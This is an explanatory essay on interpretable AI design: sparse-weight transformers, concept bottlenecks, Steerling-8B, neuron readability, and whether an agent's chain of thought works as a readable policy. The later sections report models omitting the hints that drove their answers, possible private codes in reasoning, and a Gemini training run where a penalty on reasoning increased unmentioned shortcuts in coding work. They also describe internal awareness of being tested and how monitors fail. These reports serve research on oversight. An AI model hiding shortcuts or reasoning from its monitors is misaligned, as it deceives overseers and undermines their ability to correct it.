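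When Elhage and colleagues changed a language model's activation function, the model performed about as well as before, and substantially more of its neurons seemed to respond to something a person could name in randomised, blinded tests. But they found some evidence that the new function made certain features easier to see by hiding others more deeply. The share of readable neurons may therefore rise while the rest of the model becomes harder to read.

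### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead reduced the number of connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few channels cannot easily spread a concept across many of them.

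To measure readability, the researchers looked for the smallest part of a model that could do a given job, which they call a circuit:

1. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.
2. They gave every node a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a main channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text.
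3. For each task, an optimiser searched for the fewest nodes that kept the model's loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. They counted the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes, and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

In a sparse model, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. The model could still do a task when everything outside that task's circuit was frozen, but its performance was severely damaged when only the circuit was frozen. At least on these tasks, the circuits that people read therefore determined the model's output.

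### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code contains `print("hello` and the model has to close the string. An early layer has one neuron that is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, a later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there. The model closes the string with a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

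A person can follow all of this about as easily as the three loan rules. But the four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Some but not all of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training text.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. This method can fail on long lists because the extra tokens lower the average. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. With two opening brackets among ten tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. If the same list has ten more tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one.

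When Gao and colleagues gave the whole model long lists, it made this mistake. They could also get it to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. As with the opponent's paddle in Pong, researchers found a flaw in opaque models by reading a simple one.

These successes took expert effort. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple, spent about a day on each circuit, and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, with 1,217 edges between them. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

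### The price of sparse weights

The researchers plotted how well each model predicted code against the average size of its circuits. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. This is the sloping frontier from the first section, measured for small language models. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

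Making the models bigger improved the tradeoff between readability and performance. When the total number of weights grew but the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, predictions improved and circuits shrank. A larger model then has more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than even GPT-2 small has.

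A bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros barely speed them up. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal values into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Another possibility is to train a sparse model only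 on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of individual weights in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had their own explanations, but most weights in the dense models did not. A weight can still serve many circuits and do something different in each, so a list of explained weights would not explain the model.

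### Naming concepts for text

Concept bottlenecks work at a coarser level, and designers can add them to an existing language model. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built classifiers that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Their method resembles the label-free bottleneck for images. ChatGPT writes the concepts for each category, and a separate program scores how similar each concept is to each training text. The classifiers choose a category using only the named concepts, which numbered between 208 and 476 per task.

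The similarity scores are unreliable, so the method corrects them before training. It sets a score to zero if the score is negative or if the concept came from the list for a category other than the text's true one. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of RoBERTa, the ordinary language model that Sun and colleagues built theirs on.

| Task | Concepts, uncorrected | Concepts, corrected | Ordinary RoBERTa |
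|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 categories | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews, 2 categories | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News stories, 4 categories | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia entries, 14 categories | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With the correction, the readable model lost almost no performance. But the correction uses each review's correct label to set its concept scores. Suppose "strong acting" is on the list for positive reviews. A review that praises the acting and pans everything else is negative, so its score for "strong acting" becomes zero. The model learns to report strong acting only in films that the reviewer liked, and the score then reflects the verdict more than the acting. This builds leakage into the labels, much as the species-wide labels did for birds.

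Sun and colleagues also asked people whether each concept matched its highest-scoring texts, and people rated their model better than earlier ones. This test would not reveal the problem with "strong acting", because the highest-scoring texts may well be favourable reviews that praise the acting. The uncorrected column probably better shows what named concepts can do by themselves, and the loss there was about one to five percentage points.

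Sun and colleagues extended the design to models that write text, including a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets users control its replies. They report that the design performs as well as standard models. Writing text with a fixed list of concepts is harder than sorting it, because the next word can depend on almost anything, including grammar, spelling and facts about geography. A list used to sort reviews into two kinds doesn't have to cover these.

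### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained it to use named concepts from the start. Nobody had a concept list for general text, so the team built one. A program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. A second program used these concepts to label passages in more than a trillion tokens of training text.

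Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer that people cannot read. The concept module comes after it, just before the model chooses its next tokens. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lays out the steps. The module combines the named concepts with others that training was free to define, subtracts both from the transformer's output to get a remainder, and then adds the concepts back. If $h$ is the list of numbers that determines the next token, then

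$$h = h_{\text{named}} + h_{\text{unnamed}} + h_{\text{rest}}.$$

The model scores each possible token $y$ by multiplying $h$ by a fixed list of weights $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$W_y \cdot h = W_y \cdot h_{\text{named}} + W_y \cdot h_{\text{unnamed}} + W_y \cdot h_{\text{rest}}.$$

For instance, "refund" might have a score of 5.0, with 3.0 from named concepts such as "customer complaints", 1.2 from unnamed ones and 0.8 from the remainder. A person can raise or lower the contribution of "customer complaints" and see how the score changes, without retraining the model.

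Madsen and colleagues correctly call this split exact, but exactness doesn't show that the concepts are named accurately. The remainder is whatever is left after subtraction, so the three parts would still add up to the score if the concepts had random names. Both the unnamed concepts and the remainder are side channels. How much a reader learns depends on how much of the score comes from the named concepts and whether their names are accurate.

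Madsen and colleagues report that larger models did better on both counts. With more training compute, models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed information more cleanly, and relied more on concepts and less on the remainder. If this continues, it would be the opposite of what happened to classifier systems, whose rule sets became harder to read as tasks grew. A shrinking remainder is only partly reassuring, though, because some of its information may move into the unnamed concepts.

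Guide Labs has also tried to name concepts in Steerling-8B that the company had never labelled. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes finding thousands of them, including British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" in six languages. Names that people attach after training are post-hoc explanations, even when the model is interpretable by construction in other respects.

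A post on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model look readable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this, because whatever the module adds for a concept enters the score of every token. But a score labelled "customer complaints" could carry other information, and the side channels could produce the same token without using that score. Debot and Marra's test of switching off the side channels would show how often they do.

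Steerling-8B's average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which were trained with two to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to readability and how much to less training. Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of readability more directly by training a series of smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and the researchers estimate that it would account for under 1% in the largest models.

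The concept module adds little compute because it changes little of the model. It makes only the last step readable, so a person who learns that "customer complaints" raised the score of "refund" still cannot see how the transformer classified the text as a complaint. Sparse weights make every step of a computation simpler, but they require at least 100 times as much compute.

### Perhaps ordinary neurons are readable already

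Both designs are based on the assumption that ordinary language models are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption is largely wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples that persuaded researchers that superposition occurs, but argues in the essay that researchers misread those examples.

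Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer seemed to contain almost no understandable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements like those later designers used to help deep layers learn, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In this case, changes that help a network learn also made it more readable. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions did not mix unrelated things, but they were broader, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular types.

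Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

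In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise to 90% comes partly from better tools and newer models and partly from different standards. The figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a neuron having one job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

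In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish random text from passages where a neuron fired, with 95% accuracy.

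That is impressive, but a description can still be unreliable in everyday use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and predictions based on its description are right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 1,000 passages, they would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 50. The descriptions did pass a stricter test, in which a model used them to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

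Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper, but the two uses look unrelated if one considers only what makes the neuron fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

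If these findings hold, designers may not need to accept the drawbacks of sparse weights just to get neurons that people can name. The findings are consistent with the result that single weights in dense models are hard to explain, because a neuron can have a clear job even when none of its thousands of incoming weights means much by itself. People still need a separate method to work out and describe what each neuron does.

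### What named neurons leave out

A reader who understands every neuron still has to follow how the neurons work together. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons that each layer selects for a token. At that rate, a model with 40 layers would use 12,800 neurons for each token.

Larger models need even more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for a token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed was about 20 times as high. By this measure, local readability got worse with scale, although each neuron needed might still have a clear label. A model could also make large errors on a few unusual texts with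 only a small rise in average loss.

The channels between neurons may be more tangled than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons in typical models probably do not use superposition, but expects the channels to use it because they need much more compression. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, also need their own explanation.

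A direction with a known effect can also have others. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal values, steered it towards four different tasks depending on the strength at which it was added. Two other lists each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. A label such as "adds John" therefore need not hold at every strength or in every combination. Hewitt designed these lists to behave this way, so the results do not show how often natural neurons do.

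Neurons are already useful for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

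The harder goal is to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, notes that this was one of the original reasons for studying circuits and asks how far the new results serve it. In the bracket circuit, a label saying that one channel detects opening brackets would have been correct, but it would not have been enough to predict the problem with long lists. That prediction came from knowing that the model then averaged the channel's signal.

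## Does an agent's written reasoning serve as a readable policy?

The lender's program could now be an agent built on a language model. Each month it reads a borrower's file, works through the case in a few paragraphs of English, called a chain of thought, and then waits, sends a reminder or offers a new repayment schedule. Unlike the sparse and concept-based models in the previous section, the network that writes these paragraphs was not designed to be readable, but a loan officer can follow the paragraphs easily.

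A language model computes each token from all the text so far, then adds it to the text from which it computes the next one. The written reasoning is therefore both an output of the network and an input to its next step. Suppose an agent has to multiply 17 by 24. It may write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then read those numbers back and add them to get 408. But the network may instead have computed 408 internally before writing anything, and it can then write exactly the same text without using it to reach the answer.

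*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can get from a question $e_1$, through a written reasoning step $e_2$, to a solution $e_3$. In perfect step-by-step reasoning, the solution depends only on $e_2$, while in perfect skip-step reasoning, it depends only on $e_1$. Telling them apart requires changing $e_2$ and seeing whether the solution changes, because every written step can be correct in both cases.

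### One run at a time

Unlike a rule set, a chain of thought covers only one case. A loan officer can read why the agent offered a borrower a new repayment schedule and still not know what it would have done if the borrower had moved house. An auditor who suspects that the lender penalises people for moving can't check this in a transcript, and has to run the agent on many files and compare the results. Written reasoning therefore makes only individual decisions readable, at best. When a language model writes the policy as code, a reader can also read the rules for later decisions, because the same program makes them all.

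Reading even one run can take a long time. If an agent wrote 100,000 words in a day, a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to read them all. A company with a thousand such agents would need more than 800 full-time readers.

In practice, other programs do most of the reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents in layers. The first layer uses probes, simple classifiers that work on the network's internal values. A model then reviews the agent's work, another agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond.

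OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. The monitors tested were models. In almost all of the 24 test environments, they did substantially better when they could read the agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. More capable monitors also did better, as did those that reasoned for longer.

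Agents were easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, probably because they wrote down more of their computation. Longer rule sets, by contrast, were harder to read. When an agent wrote too little, OpenAI could get more text by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the agent had used a hint in a meaningful way. These questions helped less when the reviewer saw only the agent's reply and not the new reasoning before it.

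The readers in these tests are language models. A person who relies on a second network to read the transcript and flag problems is relying on another model that nobody can read. The experiments with human readers in an earlier section give little reason to assume that people would do as well as the models.

### What legible reasoning costs

A small model that reasons at length can do about as well as a large model that reasons briefly. OpenAI trained models whose training computation varied up to a hundredfold, and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal ability on mathematics, science and programming. The small model with long reasoning was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computation to reach an answer, and it performed slightly worse than the large model would have if given the same computation for reasoning. OpenAI calls this disadvantage a "monitorability tax". The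 estimate is rough because it trained each model only once and did not count the extra waiting time.

Companies have a reason to shorten a model's reasoning, since every token costs money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to answer correctly with less reasoning. Another model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer) and for legibility to an unaided person. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

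They then tried to restore the lost information by rewarding reasoning that reveals the output. For one prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each followed by an output. Let $p_i$ be the probability of output $i$ after its own chain of thought, $\bar p_i$ its average probability after each of the chains in turn, and $L_i$ its length in tokens. The reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}.$$

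Suppose the output is the single token "reminder". Its probability is 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because the token would be equally likely whichever of them the model had written.

A model could also earn this reward with a private code, for instance by writing "Well" before every reminder and "So" before every new schedule. The method discourages this by penalising the model when a given text is followed by different outputs than before, so that words keep their meaning.

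The extra training recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80% of the saving in tokens, but on competition mathematics it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on the two other sets of questions that Anwar and colleagues tested. Legible reasoning therefore required some extra computation here but did not reduce accuracy, a better tradeoff than that of the sparse models, which required a hundredfold increase in computation.

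### Tampering with a step

Written reasoning is of little use as a readable policy if it doesn't affect what the agent does. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several of the earliest, simple tests for this, including asking for the answer without any reasoning and replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning was probably unnecessary. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the results of such tests on Claude models varied widely from task to task.

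Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied why. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Take a question that the model answers correctly after at least three written steps.
2. Change one step, for example by altering a number or asserting that a wrong option is right.
3. Delete everything after the changed step.
4. Make the model continue from there, and see whether it still gets the right answer.

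The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, over 21,238 such continuations.

| Task | Accuracy before tampering | Recovered silently | Corrected the error openly | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more often an error in the text changed the answer. The kinds of error differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also ran matched comparisons. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics and 64.5% in harder, multi-step arithmetic. Errors in words changed 6.5% of the answers in school mathematics.

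Only the last column is reliable. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer. But the split between silent recovery and open correction depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that sorted the cases. Across four versions of those instructions, it counted between 4% and 89% of the remaining cases as silent recovery.

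A model that recovers from an error in its text may still be using the text, since it may have read the error and corrected it. A model may also follow an error only because the error is stated confidently and the model is uncertain about the subject. This could explain why 53.7% of the errors carried through on questions about global facts. Errors that carry through show that text can change the answer, but not that the model's own reasoning produced the original answer. Jia and Mu therefore make no claim about whether the text reflects the network's internal computation.

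Errors carried through less often in a small model with special training in reasoning. Today's agents have had far more of this training, so the percentages for Gemma are a poor guide to them. The effect of difficulty is likely to be more general, because a network has a limited number of layers and can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. It has to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation and read them back.

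### Reasons left out

An agent's written reasoning can also influence its decision while omitting the most important reason for it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint only 1% to 20% of the time. It also cites a 2026 comparison of 12 open models in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's score better than size did.

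A lending agent that behaved this way could write sound paragraphs about income and late payments when it had based its decision on the borrower's postcode. The unprinted score in the first section's loan example had the same effect.

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes this worse is mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a result in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. OpenAI found no meaningful decline in monitorability in two of its own large training runs, and some improvement early on. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that such early improvements are not universal and depend strongly on the training data, especially its diversity. The studies also differ in whether they measure faithfulness or monitorability, and a text can be faithful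 in what it includes but still hard to monitor because of what it leaves out.

### A penalty in the wrong place

An accident at Google shows how quickly training can separate what a model writes from what it does. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

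Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The frequency of terms related to shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

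If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as the signs of them, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, although this comparison covers only two runs. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* suggests that rewarding the reasoning text can make it more useful if the text that scores well also leads the model to a better output, but can do harm if the two goals conflict. They conflicted in Google's run because shortcuts still raised the output's score while admitting to them lowered the text's score. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does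 not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Leakage without a fixed layer

This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck, where training made the "has stripes" score carry information about more than stripes. Training can do the same to written reasoning, which is also a representation that a network learned to produce because it helped earn a reward. The private code that Anwar and colleagues guard against would be leakage of this kind, with ordinary English words carrying information beyond their usual meaning.

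However, the concept layer is a fixed part of the network, so its designers know where any side channel is and can switch it off. Free text has no such boundary, because when the lending agent chooses an action, its attention layers draw not only on the reasoning but also directly on the borrower's file and on internal values computed for every earlier token. Nobody can close these other paths without removing information that the agent needs. The closest available test is to replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens, but the model never had to work with that kind of text in training.

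Corrections are less dependable for the same reason. A radiologist who changes "bone spurs" from 2 to 0 knows which number the label predictor will receive. But if an officer deletes a mistaken sentence about a borrower's debts, the agent may restore it from the file, as Gemma usually did with altered sums.

The comparison with low fidelity is even less exact. A researcher can measure the fidelity of extracted rules because they give an output for every input, whereas a chain of thought about one borrower doesn't predict the decision on the next. Even if the agent always takes the action its chain of thought recommends, which would count as perfect fidelity, the chain of thought can be wrong about why the agent acted.

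Free text avoids the problem of incomplete concept lists. An agent can write about a borrower's divorce or a bank's clerical error even if nobody labelled those concepts in advance. But the agent can also leave them out, whereas a concept bottleneck model must give every concept on its list a value for each input.

### Less on the page

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, described monitoring written reasoning as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Results from late 2026 support the warning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it follows instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, called controllability.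 A model that scores high on either could leave important steps out of its text.

Wang and colleagues found that models solve more problems without written reasoning when the underlying network has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts ordinary text better. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

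Earlier evidence had seemed reassuring because it showed that models had little control over their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on instructions such as writing the reasoning only in lowercase letters, and none succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. In one small model, reinforcement learning cut the score by more than a factor of ten. The later finding that reinforcement learning can raise controllability suggests that the effect depends on how developers train the model.

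Perplexity is the more awkward of these causes, because lowering it is one of the main ways to improve a language model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the relationship between perplexity and monitorability is consistent, and asks every leading company to publish its figures. draganover also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its internal values through the same layers several times. Looping lets a network do more steps in a row before it has to produce any text.

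Safety researchers are concerned that Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Another critic objects in *Astra is hard to monitor* that OpenAI relies on reading the model's reasoning for key evidence of its alignment. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that OpenAI itself reported Astra's reasoning to be less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

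For trees and rules, the tradeoff arose because restricting the model's form could reduce its performance. A capable model that reasons in text can still write clear reasoning, but it has less need to as it improves. A developer who wants the computation to stay in the text may therefore have to accept a smaller model that reasons at greater length.

### Putting internal activity into words

If a model writes out less of its computation, researchers can try to translate its internal values into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to describe a list of internal values in English. The second receives only the description and has to reconstruct the original values. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the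 reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to contain much of the information in the values.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that in some cases the model's internal values encoded that it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods. In another test, agents with the tool were better at diagnosing a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

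The English description is itself a bottleneck, so the objection to the others applies to it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being faithful or understandable. The two copies could settle on phrases that the second copy interprets differently than a person would. In their tests, the descriptions did become more informative during training. But a description is still a post-hoc explanation of what the network represents at one point, which may not be what determines its next action.

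Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work. It now prioritises research that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because it is concerned that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Tools that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors for Anthropic's deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
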